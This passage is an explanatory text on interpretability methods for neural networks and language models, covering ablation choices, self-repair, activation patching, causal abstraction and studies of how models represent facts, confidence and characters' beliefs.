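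Human patients show the same contrast. According to Bullinaria, patient PW read 67 per cent of concrete words and 13 per cent of abstract ones, while patient CAV read 36 per cent of concrete words and 55 per cent of abstract ones. Each patient did better than the other on one kind of word, which is hard to explain if both kinds depend on a single shared resource. One might conclude that the brain handles the two kinds in different places.

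The network uses all of its parts to read both concrete and abstract words. Its two routes do different jobs, but it would be wrong to conclude that one reads concrete words and the other reads abstract words. Concrete words have richer meanings and get more help from the clean-up units, so they survive damage to the direct route better. Abstract words get less of this help, so losing the clean-up units affects them less.

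Plaut also looked at individual lesions instead of averages. According to Malharin and colleagues, damage to the direct route mostly impaired performance on abstract words and damage to the clean-up route mostly impaired performance on concrete ones, but random damage to either route could produce either deficit. Malharin and colleagues found something similar in a simpler network with no intermediate layer. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and deleted between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections from letters to meanings. Most of the 100 damaged networks did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Two patients with opposite deficits could therefore have injuries in the same place. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes the statistical point that apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism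 can be the two tails of a bell curve.

Bullinaria thinks many such double dissociations come from using networks that are too small. In a small network, one unit can contribute so much to an output that deleting it changes the output drastically, and the unit is in effect a module. In Bullinaria's network, many single contributions were larger than the total they fed into when there were 30 hidden units, because other contributions offset them, but very few were when there were 100. When Bullinaria and Nick Chater enlarged their networks, the double dissociations became single ones, in which the items a network learned most easily were also the last it lost.

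Bullinaria still gives Plaut's result some weight, because the two routes do contribute differently to the two kinds of word. In Bullinaria's view, the remaining disagreement is about whether to call the routes modules. Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general method for discovering cognitive structure, and that researchers have to judge each case on its merits. A double dissociation between two facts in a language model would therefore be evidence that the two heads do different things, but finding out whether either head holds a fact would take further work.

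### What to put in a component's place

An experimenter cannot simply leave a component out of a transformer, because later layers need some value to work with. If A(x) is the component's value on input x, the main options are:

- zero ablation: replace A(x) with 0;
- mean ablation: replace A(x) with E[A(X)], its average over many inputs;
- resample ablation: replace A(x) with A(x′), where x′ is another input chosen at random;
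- optimal ablation: replace A(x) with a*, the constant that does the least harm.

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the last of these. They define the constant as:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X with A = a), M(X))]

M(X) is the intact model's prediction, M(X with A = a) is its prediction when the component is fixed at a, and L measures how much the two predictions differ. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, the step-by-step method also used to train networks.

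All four replacements remove everything the component had to say about the current input, but they can have very different effects. Suppose a component has the value 11 on prompts about Paris and 9 on prompts about Rome, and that the two kinds of prompt are equally common. Later layers turn the value into a gap between the logits for "Paris" and "Rome":

logit for "Paris" − logit for "Rome" = 4 × (value − 10)

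The intact model gives the right city a probability of about 98 per cent. If an experimenter sets the value to 0, the gap is −40, and the model answers "Rome" with near certainty whatever the prompt. If the experimenter uses the mean, 10, the model gives each city 50 per cent. With a resampled value, the model gives 98 per cent to the right city half the time and to the wrong one the other half. The mean is also the optimal constant in this example, but it need not be in a real network, where later layers respond to a value in more complicated ways.

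Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. It can delete information the model needed, or it can spoof the model by inserting misleading information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or ends up in a state it never reached in training. An experimenter who wants to know how much a component matters is interested in the harm from deletion. In the example, setting the value to 0 spoofs the model, which then acts as though it had strong evidence for Rome rather than no information about the city.

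No replacement that ignores the input can give a lower average loss than the optimal constant. If a method inserts random values, its average loss is the average of the losses each value would produce if used every time, and the optimal constant's loss cannot be higher than that average. Li and Janson therefore attribute any extra loss under the other three methods entirely to spoofing.

They measured this extra loss in GPT-2 small by ablating attention heads and MLP layers one at a time on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For comparison, they also used counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a prompt that differs only in its names. Counterfactual ablation causes relatively little spoofing, but someone has to design suitable pairs of prompts for each task, and some tasks may have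 none.

| Replacement | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of loss under this method (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from setting its output to zero, not from the loss of the information it carried. A model may therefore stop answering "Paris" after someone zeroes a head even if that head held no information about Paris.

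Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation does not remove spoofing completely, since any constant may carry information to later layers. The best constant also depends on the prompts used to find it. If the right answer to most of them were "Paris", that constant might push the model towards "Paris", and a component that normally computes the answer would seem unimportant.

The choice of replacement affects both where a fact seems to be processed and how well a proposed circuit seems to explain a behaviour. Li and Janson repeated Meng and colleagues' restoration experiment on GPT-2 XL, but hid the subject with a fitted constant instead of noise. Noise leaves some information about the subject in place. The average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6 per cent to 12.3 per cent with noise and to 8.7 per cent with the constant. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last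 token recovered 20.2 per cent of the lost probability with noise and 42.6 per cent with the constant. The middle layers looked more involved with noise than with the constant. For groups of layers centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 7.0 per cent with noise and 1.7 per cent with the constant.

### Removing one direction

To project out a direction from an activation h, an experimenter takes a vector d of length one along that direction and computes:

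h′ = h − (h · d)d

The dot product h · d measures how far h extends along d. If h = (3, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), then h · d = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, and the part to remove is 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08). Subtracting this from h gives h′ = (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along d because h′ · d = 0.

Both coordinates changed, and the second changed sign, although the experimenter removed only one property. When features are in superposition, removing d also removes part of any feature that overlaps with it. Researchers have used the same operation on directions that seem to encode preferences, where this side effect could easily be mistaken for a change in what the model prefers.

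Projecting out a direction is a form of zero ablation, so spoofing can occur here as well. Suppose the average activation is m = (2, 2), which extends 2.8 along d. A value of 2.6 is then quite ordinary, while a value of zero may be one that later layers have never received. Li and Janson use a version that removes only the difference from the average:

h′ = h − ((h − m) · d)d

For the same h, this gives (3.12, 1.16). Both versions remove all the information that the direction carried about this input, but the first moves the activation by 2.6 and the second by only 0.2.

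After a direction is removed at one layer, later layers can still add to it. The model can therefore recover the erased property, so behaviour that persists after the ablation is not evidence that the direction was irrelevant.

### Self-repair

Later components can also compensate for an ablation by changing their output. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues removed attention layers from a language model and found that another layer often compensated, which they named the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of the most likely token. The Hydra effect appeared even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage such compensation.

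In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda extended this work to individual attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of specially chosen prompts. They found that self-repair was common but incomplete, and that it varied a lot from prompt to prompt. Sometimes the model overcorrected, so that removing a head that supported an answer made the answer more likely.

Suppose an attention head adds 3 to the logit for "Paris". When an experimenter removes it, a backup head that was previously idle adds 2. The logit falls by only 1:

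observed loss = 3 − 2 = 1

A drop of 3 would have cut the odds of "Paris" against a rival token by a factor of about 20, but a drop of 1 cuts them by a factor of only 2.7. If the backup added 3, the experimenter would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the head had nothing to do with Paris. A null result therefore does not show that a state is absent. The same problem arose with Alice's two reasons for going to the office.

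A model can compensate for the loss of an attention head without keeping a second copy of the fact, so compensation does not show that a second copy exists. Rushing and Nanda traced part of the compensation to the step just before the final matrix, where the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head's output can make the residual stream vector shorter, and the rescaling then enlarges whatever remains. Another part came from small groups of neurons that normally lower the answer's score and lower it less when the head is gone.

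Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *SCIURus* that removing a single component from a large model often has little effect. They therefore supplement single ablations with COAR, a method that removes many random sets of components and uses linear regression to estimate how much each component matters.

In the example with the two heads, suppose each head has a 20 per cent chance of being absent in any given trial. Removing the first head has an effect of 1 when the backup is present and 3 when it is absent, so its estimated effect is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Removing the backup has no effect when the first head is present and an effect of 2 when it is absent, so its estimated effect is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Single ablations would have given 1 and 0. COAR detects the backup, but its estimate for the first head is still less than half of the 3 that the head normally contributes.

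COAR does not measure self-repair. An ablation might have little effect because several heads were already supplying the same information, and none of them changed what it did. To distinguish this redundancy from self-repair, an experimenter has to compare each component's contribution before and after the ablation. In the example, the second head's contribution rises from 0 to 2, which indicates self-repair.

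### Factual recall and uncertainty

Teplica and colleagues used these methods to test whether a model's answers and its uncertainty about them come from the same parts of the network. People hold beliefs with more or less confidence, so if a model has belief-like states, it would be odd for an answer to be in one part of the network and the model's confidence in it to be in a quite different part.

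They studied eight Llama and Gemma models, with two to thirteen billion parameters, on five sets of questions that mostly test recall of facts. They had each model answer every question 32 times and recorded the proportion of correct answers. They then trained a probe to predict this proportion from the model's last-layer activations before it answered.

In one experiment, Teplica and colleagues zeroed a single attention or MLP layer at a time and measured the change in the model's accuracy and in the probe's output. The two changes tended to go together. If recall and uncertainty used separate parts of the model, removing some layers should have harmed the answers without affecting the probe's output, and removing others should have affected only the probe's output. The match between the changes was better than chance, as estimated by shuffling the layers, in 36 of 38 combinations of model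 and question set. The COAR experiments gave the same result in all but one case.

They also ran a patching experiment, blanking out the subject of a question and restoring activations one location at a time. Mostly the same locations restored the right answer and the probe's confidence. One exception came when they asked who owns Google Street View. Restoring the token "Google" made the model less likely to answer "Google" but raised the probe's confidence. The attention heads that carried information about the answer to the last token were often in different layers from those that carried the information the probe used.

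Teplica and colleagues conclude that largely the same parts of a model handle both answering and confidence, and suggest that confidence comes from the process of answering rather than from a separate calculation. The evidence is good for whole layers, but a layer contains many heads and thousands of neurons, and some of these could still handle answering while others handle confidence. The match was also loose in the single-layer experiment, where the change in the probe's output explained a median of 33 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

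General damage to the model could also explain some of the match. Teplica and colleagues note that zeroing an early or late MLP layer sometimes leaves a model unable to write coherently, which would disturb both measures even if they were otherwise unrelated. Their main test also ignored whether the probe's output rose or fell, because severe damage sometimes raised it. A layer could therefore count as shared even if removing it made the model less accurate and the probe more confident. In a stricter test, which required the probe's output to match the damaged model's actual accuracy, the results were still better than chance in 27 of the 38 combinations.

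### World knowledge and stated beliefs

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a separation instead. Mechanist is a system of AI agents that forms hypotheses about how other models work and tests them experimentally. In one study, it looked for attention heads that help a model distinguish facts from what someone is said to believe.

Wang and colleagues used three kinds of prompt. "World knowledge" prompts ask for a fact, such as where the 2026 World Cup final is held (New Jersey). The other two kinds first state that James believes the final is in Los Angeles. "Personal belief" prompts then ask where the final is held in reality, and "attributed belief" prompts ask where James thinks it is held.

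The attributed beliefs belong to James, Mary or an unnamed speaker who says "I believe", not to the model. "Personal belief" refers to the model's ability to give the true answer after reading that somebody disagrees with it. That is closer to a belief of the model's own, but the question in the prompt is about reality, not about what the model thinks.

To find candidate heads, Mechanist calculated how sensitive the scores for right answers were to each head's weights, and excluded heads that mattered a lot for plain factual questions. It then zeroed the candidates. The clearest results came from Pythia-1B, a model with about one billion parameters. Zeroing one head in layer 4 lowered accuracy on what James thinks from 0.86 to 0.34, while accuracy on reality stayed at 0.71. Zeroing three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 lowered accuracy on reality from 0.78 to 0.21, while accuracy on what James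 thinks rose to 1.00.

This is the stronger kind of double dissociation, because the first ablation leaves the model better at one task than the second does, and the second leaves it better at the other task. General damage is an unlikely explanation. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose only from 7.96 to 8.05 after the first ablation and to 8.23 after the second. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads had little effect.

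It is less clear what the heads do. An answer counted as correct if the model gave it a higher probability than the one alternative, so guessing would produce an accuracy of about 0.5. Accuracy fell well below that after either ablation. Without the layer 4 head, the model usually gave the true location when the prompt asked what James thinks. Without the other three heads, it usually gave James's answer when the prompt asked about reality. The model still had both answers but was choosing the wrong one.

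The three later heads may therefore do something simpler than represent beliefs, such as suppress a phrase that has just appeared in the prompt. Without them, the model would repeat "Los Angeles" whatever the question is, which would explain why accuracy on James's belief became perfect. The layer 4 head might do the reverse and carry the phrase forward, but then removing it should have made questions about reality easier, and Wang and colleagues report no such improvement. As with Plaut's network, we can't infer what each part does from a clean separation between two tasks. One could test the copying idea with prompts that mention Los Angeles without saying that anybody believes anything about it.

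The selection method also favoured heads that affected only one task. Mechanist counted a set of heads as localised only if zeroing it lowered accuracy by at least 0.30 on the target task and by no more than 0.10 on the other two, so heads that served both belief tasks would have failed. It also used the same collection of facts to find the heads and to check the effects of removing them.

The model could still answer plain factual questions after either ablation, so neither one erased its information about the World Cup. Zeroing the three later heads left it unable to give the correct answer when a prompt contained a conflicting claim. Under the definition of a belief-like state, this ablation changed how the information guides output but did not remove the information.

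Mechanist also tried strengthening the heads instead of removing them. A probe classified each question by kind, and the system then amplified the matching heads. On facts not used in the search, this raised overall accuracy by 8.8 percentage points in Pythia-1B, compared with 3.1 points from a prompt specifying the kind of answer to give. Amplifying a head can evidently be useful even when removing it does not isolate a single ability, since the largest gain, 15.3 points, was in the smaller Pythia-410M, where the ablations had not separated the abilities cleanly.

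The heads for questions about reality were harder to isolate in larger models. Three were enough in Pythia-1B, but the set had nine heads in Qwen2.5-3B and 25 in both Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B. An experimenter who removed heads one at a time from these larger models could easily miss the ability.

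## Replacing activations

Ablation can show that a model depends on a component, but it reveals little about what information the component carries. Activation patching replaces the component's activation with one from a different input. If the two inputs differ in only one respect, an experimenter can test whether the component carries information about that difference.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the method with a pair of prompts about landmarks. It needs three runs:

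1. In the original run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in" and answers "Rome".
2. In the counterfactual run, it reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris". The experimenter saves the activation of one component, such as an attention head.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter replaces that component's activation with the saved one. The model computes everything after it as usual.

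If the model now answers "Paris", the component helps it recall where landmarks are.

### Measuring the effect of a patch

Most patches change the model's confidence without changing its answer, so experimenters usually measure the difference between two logits. Suppose that in the original run "Rome" has a logit of 15 and "Paris" has 11. The difference is 4, which makes "Rome" about 55 times as probable. After the patch the logits are 13.5 and 12.5, and the difference is 1. Makelov and colleagues use this measure:

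fractional decrease = 1 − (patched difference ÷ original difference) = 1 − 1/4 = 75%

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 100 per cent means the two answers are equally likely. Above 100 per cent, the model prefers "Paris". Other experimenters divide the change by the gap between the original and counterfactual runs. If the difference in the counterfactual run is −4, that gap is 8, and the same patch scores 3/8, or 37.5 per cent. A percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what the experimenter divided by.

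A stricter measure is interchange accuracy, the share of patched runs in which the model gives the answer the experimenter predicted. The patch in the example fails on this measure because the model still answers "Rome". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) prefer interchange accuracy because the fractional measure can be large when the model's output has barely changed. With only two possible answers, for example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right one from 0.505 to 0.5025 produces a fractional decrease of about 50 per cent. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often support the same answer. Three patches that each remove half of the logit difference could together reverse the answer, although none would alone.

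The location of the patch also matters. Replacing the whole residual stream at the last token after the final layer always changes the answer to "Paris", because the logits depend only on that vector. This shows that the model was about to write "Paris" in the counterfactual run, which was already clear from that run's output. An experiment is more informative if the experimenter predicts that the patch will produce an answer that neither run gave.

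### Causal abstraction

To make such a prediction, an experimenter needs a hypothesis about the steps between input and output. In causal abstraction, the hypothesis takes the form of a causal model, a small program with named variables. For example, suppose a sentence says that Mary and John went to the store and then breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 small completes it with "Mary", and it might do so in two steps:

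position = first or second, depending on where the repeated name first appeared

answer = the name in the other position

The repeated name, "John", appears second, so the answer is the first name, "Mary". In a counterfactual sentence, Anna and Tom go to the store and Anna gives away the milk. Here the repeated name appears first, so the answer is "Tom". If we copy the value of *position* from the second sentence to the first, the causal model outputs the second name in the first sentence, "John". The network gave "John" in neither original run, so if a patch makes it answer "John", the patch has probably transferred a position and not a name.

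The experimenter aligns each variable with some part of the network, swaps both in the same way, and checks whether:

output of the network with the part swapped = output of the causal model with the variable swapped

Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts. If it is 100%, the causal model is an abstraction of the network, meaning that it leaves out detail but correctly predicts the effect of every swap.

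The replaced part can be a neuron, an attention head, or a direction in the model's activations. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to look for a direction, or a small set of directions called a subspace, along which swapping the activation produces the predicted outputs. Makelov and colleagues used it to find a direction for *position* in GPT-2 small's residual stream after layer 8. Swapping the activation along that direction reversed the model's choice of name in 74.8 per cent of cases.

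Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got about 70 per cent, then looked for the same information in the layer's individual attention heads. No single head scored above zero, and the two most important heads together scored less than 20 per cent. The position is therefore spread over many heads, although the model also carries it along a single direction in the residual stream. This is a real example of information that is both distributed and discrete, which critics of Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought was possible in a network.

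### Tracking what characters believe

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used causal abstraction to study how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about beliefs. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt asks what one of them believes a container holds and tells the model to answer "unknown" if that character has no belief about it. The model got 95 per cent of these questions right, and 92 per cent when the story also said who could see whom. Each patching experiment used 80 pairs of stories whose questions the model answered correctly.

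In their causal model, each character, container and drink has an ordering ID, a label that marks it as the first or second of its kind. The answer then takes two steps, which Prakash and colleagues call lookbacks:

1. The binding lookback finds the drink that goes with the character and container in the question. If the question is about Carla and the cup, which both came second, the result is "second drink".
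2. The answer lookback follows that label to the word itself, "coffee".

In a lookback, information at a late token acts as a pointer. An attention head matches this pointer with an address at an earlier token and copies what the model has stored there to the late token.

To test the second step, Prakash and colleagues wrote a counterfactual story that reversed the order of the characters and containers and changed the drinks. In it, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer to the question about her is "tea". They then copied the residual stream vector at the last token from this story into the original one. If that vector contained the drink itself, the model should answer "tea". If it contained only the pointer "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer".

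Patching activations between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer". Patching after layer 56 made it answer "tea" in all 80 cases. "Beer" is not the right answer to either question, and it is hard to explain why a patch would produce it unless the model carries a position in the earlier layers and retrieves the word later.

Similar swaps located the earlier steps. Between layers 33 and 38, the vector at each drink's token also carries the ordering IDs of its character and container. Between layers 20 and 34, the characters' and containers' own tokens carry those IDs.

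A further lookback handles sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." Prakash and colleagues took a story in which one character could not see the other's actions and patched in activations from a version in which he could. Patching the visibility sentence at layers 10 to 23 changed the answer from "unknown" to the right drink, as did patching the tokens after it from layer 31 onwards. In the layers between, neither patch worked alone, but patching both places together did. Prakash and colleagues' explanation is that the lookback works only if a pointer and an address match. An experimenter who patched only one place at a time would have concluded that these layers did not matter.

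The evidence for the mechanism is strong, but most of it may not be specific to belief. In these stories, a character either has a true belief about a container or has none. Asking what Bob put in the bottle would get the same answer as asking what he believes is in it, and the model could use the same two lookbacks for both questions. The paper builds on earlier work about how models track which property belongs to which object. The visibility lookback is more specific to belief, but Prakash and colleagues could not determine exactly what information it retrieves.

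### One slot for belief and reality

A better test of belief uses stories in which a character is wrong. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, wrote prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Each prompt ends with either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is", and the model must supply the colour. They randomised the order of the first two sentences so a model could not succeed by repeating the last colour. Their main tests used Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, with a few worked examples in the prompt.

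Steele and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a subspace that controls the answer to belief questions. When they replaced its contents with those from a prompt about a different colour, the model gave that colour as Anna's belief. They then made the same swap on questions about reality. This should have had little effect if the model stored beliefs separately from facts, but a subspace found with one kind of question controlled answers to the other kind 87 to 95 per cent as well. They call this subspace a value slot.

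The model also uses the same slot for beliefs it has to infer, as in prompts where Anna sees Ben paint the cup blue but does not see it repainted red. In Qwen2.5-14B, a subspace found with stated beliefs had 74 per cent as much control over inferred ones, and a subspace found with inferred beliefs had 79 per cent as much control over stated ones. But the two kinds of belief reach the slot in different ways. Changing which painter the character saw changed 98.5 per cent of the model's answers about inferred beliefs, while adding a sentence about who saw what changed none of its answers about stated ones.

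A second mechanism, which Steele and colleagues call a router, acts at the last token of the question and determines whether the model answers according to a belief or reality. They took a separate prompt stating that someone believes a different object is, say, green, and copied part of its activation into a question that the model would normally answer with the cup's real colour, red. If the patch had carried a colour, the model would have answered "green". In every case it instead answered "blue", the colour Anna believed the cup to be, so the patch had changed whose point of view the model answered from.

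A different subspace, the reality router, switches answers from belief to reality. When Steele and colleagues substituted one router for the other, the wrong router had at most 16 per cent of the correct one's effect in the three main models. Removing the routers from ordinary runs also lowered accuracy. In OLMo-2-7B, it fell from 96 per cent to zero on belief questions without the belief router, and from 100 per cent to 2 per cent on reality questions without the reality router. Removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect.

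The shared slot is a problem for the idea that each belief has its own component. If an experimenter had asked only about Anna's beliefs and labelled the slot "Anna's belief about the cup", every swap would have changed the answer as expected. The label would still be wrong, because the same subspace also controls the model's answer about the cup's real colour.

Only the slot, router and prompt together correspond to Anna's belief that the cup is blue. Steele and colleagues think the model rereads the colour from the prompt when the question arrives, rather than keeping it in a dedicated store. Ablating the belief router would therefore disturb answers about many beliefs, and ablating the slot would disturb answers about many facts as well. This fits the Pythia-1B ablations, after which the model still had both answers but chose the wrong one. An experimenter can still change a single answer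 about Anna by changing the slot's contents while the model answers that question. The result is therefore evidence against each belief having its own component, but not against functional discreteness, which requires only that beliefs can change one at a time.

Steele and colleagues also trained a probe on the activations at the colour words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probe classified with perfect accuracy whether a colour came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality, but the subspace that controls the answer does not distinguish between the two. One might have concluded from the probe alone that the model stores beliefs and facts separately.

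Both studies concern beliefs that a model attributes to characters, which it may not handle the same way as any beliefs of its own. Even the questions about reality are only about what the prompt presents as true, since the model has no other information about an imaginary cup. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the states they found are beliefs.

### Amplifying one of two answers

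Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, come closer to studying a model's own beliefs by prompting it with a claim that contradicts what it knows. One prompt contains the false claim that George Auriol worked in London, followed by a question about where he worked. The correct answer, Paris, does not appear in the prompt. They used only questions that the model answered correctly without the false claim. The models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, reasoned in writing before they gave a final answer.

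Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measure how strongly each answer is present during the reasoning by patching activations into a different prompt. They take an activation from the reasoning, insert it in place of "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue. They do this at several layers, and the activation counts towards Paris if any of the continuations mentions Paris. The belief dominance of Paris is the share of activations that count towards it. If belief dominance is 0.60 for Paris and 0.15 for London, the difference is 0.45 in favour of Paris.

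The median difference in favour of the true answer was 0.45 in Gemma and 0.61 in Llama when the prompt contained no false claim. The difference fell to −0.35 in Gemma and 0.21 in Llama when the prompt asserted a false answer. Mentioning the false answer in a neutral sentence, such as one saying that London is a city, lowered it only to 0.34 and 0.49. The measure therefore depends on the prompt's claims and not just its words.

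Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then tested whether dominance affects the final answer. They took an activation h′ that encoded the answer the model had not chosen and added it to the activation h at regular intervals during the reasoning:

new h = (h + αh′) × (length of h ÷ length of h + αh′)

The number α sets the strength of the intervention, and the last factor keeps the activation at its original length. The experiment was also run on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen." The sensible reading of "it" is the flower, and the rival reading is the bee.

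| Task and answer amplified | Success in Gemma | Success in Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Facts: false answer | 85.4% | 75.5% |
| Facts: true answer | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Pronouns: implausible reading | 67.3% | 82.6% |
| Pronouns: plausible reading | 73.5% | 71.4% |

An intervention counted as successful if it moved the difference between the two answers' logits in the intended direction, even if only from 3 to 2.9. This would happen half the time by chance. The success rates of 66.7 to 85.4 per cent therefore do not show how often the model changed its answer.

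It is also unclear whether the intervention amplified a belief. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define beliefs broadly, as representations of concepts that emerge in response to an input. But a representation of London is not a belief that Auriol worked there. Amplifying it could make the model more likely to write "London" for the same reason that amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge direction made Claude talk about the bridge. One could check this by amplifying the London representation and asking which river runs through the city where Auriol worked. A model that had come to believe the false claim should answer "the Thames".

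Another of their experiments suggests that these states affect more than the final answer. Given 30 labelled examples, the models learned to classify the dominance of an answer in their own activations as low, medium or high. On factual questions they were right 42 to 54 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. When the experimenters injected an activation encoding the false answer, Gemma rated that answer's dominance as high in 47 per cent of cases, up from 17 per cent. The question's text was the same, so the rating depended at least partly on the model's internal state.

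### Injecting a belief about a user

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, use a task in which one can calculate what an agent with a given belief should do. A simulated user chooses one of three flights in each of five rounds, and the model tries to recommend the flight the user will choose. The flights differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops. The user gives each feature a fixed weight, which the model has to infer from earlier choices. An ideal assistant would update its beliefs about these weights by Bayes' rule:

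new probability of the weights ∝ probability of the user's choice given those weights × old probability of the weights

It would then recommend the flight with the highest expected value to the user.

Tsvilodub and colleagues compared two versions of Gemma-2 9B, one trained further on the ideal assistant's recommendations and the other on the flights the user actually chose. The first agreed with the ideal assistant 84 per cent of the time and the second 69 per cent. Probes could decode beliefs about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both, though more accurately in the first.

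To inject a belief, Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged the activations from 500 examples in which the ideal assistant held that belief most strongly. They then replaced each activation h with an equal mixture of h and the average v:

h′ = 0.5h + 0.5v

The researchers replaced activations at 33 consecutive tokens in eight consecutive layers. Suppose the model is about to recommend a cheap flight with two stops over an expensive direct one. Injecting the belief that the user wants few stops should make it recommend the direct flight instead. If the cheap flight is also direct, the injection should not change the recommendation.

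The score, balanced accuracy, is the average of the model's accuracy when the recommendation should change and its accuracy when it should not. An injection that never changes the recommendation scores about 50 per cent at best. The model trained on the ideal assistant scored 77 per cent, and the one trained on the user's choices scored 52 per cent. A random vector of the same length barely changed the recommendations.

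The comparison with a random vector shows that the size of the disturbance does not explain the result, but it is a weak test because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any direction the model uses. The score is better evidence because, to score well, the injected belief has to change the recommendations it should and leave the others unchanged, for preferences in both directions on all four features. Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella example sets the same standard.

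The model trained on the user's choices seems to have had useful beliefs that it did not fully use. When Tsvilodub and colleagues calculated the best flight themselves from the beliefs that the probes read from it, agreement with the ideal assistant rose from 69 to 78 per cent. For the other model, the same calculation raised agreement only from 84 to 86 per cent. Injecting the better-trained model's beliefs into the weaker one raised its balanced accuracy from 52 to 61 per cent, still well short of 77.

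Changing the activation at only one token and layer had no effect. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that the belief is distributed across several tokens and layers. The model may instead hold several copies of the belief, so that the unchanged ones outweigh the altered one. In either case, patching one location at a time would have given no sign that the belief mattered.

These beliefs never appear in the prompt, and the model uses them to choose what to recommend. They are therefore better candidates for the model's working beliefs than the colours in the stories about Anna. But they are beliefs about what a user prefers, and changing them is different from steering the model's own choices.

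### Patches that open a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues argue that patching a direction can succeed even if the model never uses that direction to carry the information. A patch works only if the activation differs along the direction between the two runs and changes along the direction affect the output. A direction can meet both conditions by pointing halfway between a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and a dormant direction, which would affect the output but does not normally vary.

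They illustrate this with a network that copies its input. It has three hidden units:

hidden = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit = x

The third unit carries the signal. The first is disconnected and the second is dormant. To patch along a direction v of length one, the experimenter computes:

patched hidden = original hidden + ((counterfactual hidden − original hidden) · v)v

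If the original input is 1 and the counterfactual input is 5, the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Their difference is (4, 0, 4), and its component along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), the direction halfway between the first two units, is (2, 2, 0). Patching along v adds this component to the original vector, which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the counterfactual output, but the patch did not change the third unit, which carries the signal. It used the difference in the first unit to activate the second.

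In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look in layer 8's MLP for *position*, the variable in the two-name task. Earlier work had found that this layer contributes very little to the task. They then repeated the patch without the disconnected part of the direction and compared both patches with patching the whole MLP.

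| What they patched | Fractional decrease | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in its original answer, but oddly, patching one direction within it had the opposite effect. In the residual stream, all three patches had consistent effects. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction in the MLP even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. They found the same pattern with facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along one direction could change the model's answer about the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, but patching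 the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

Wu and colleagues reply that these are facts about how the network represents information, not illusions, and that a good method should find them. They also argue that the test gives wrong results. In the toy network, the direction of the third unit, (0, 0, 1), is the one that carries the signal. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20 per cent of the full effect, so the test would reject the right direction.

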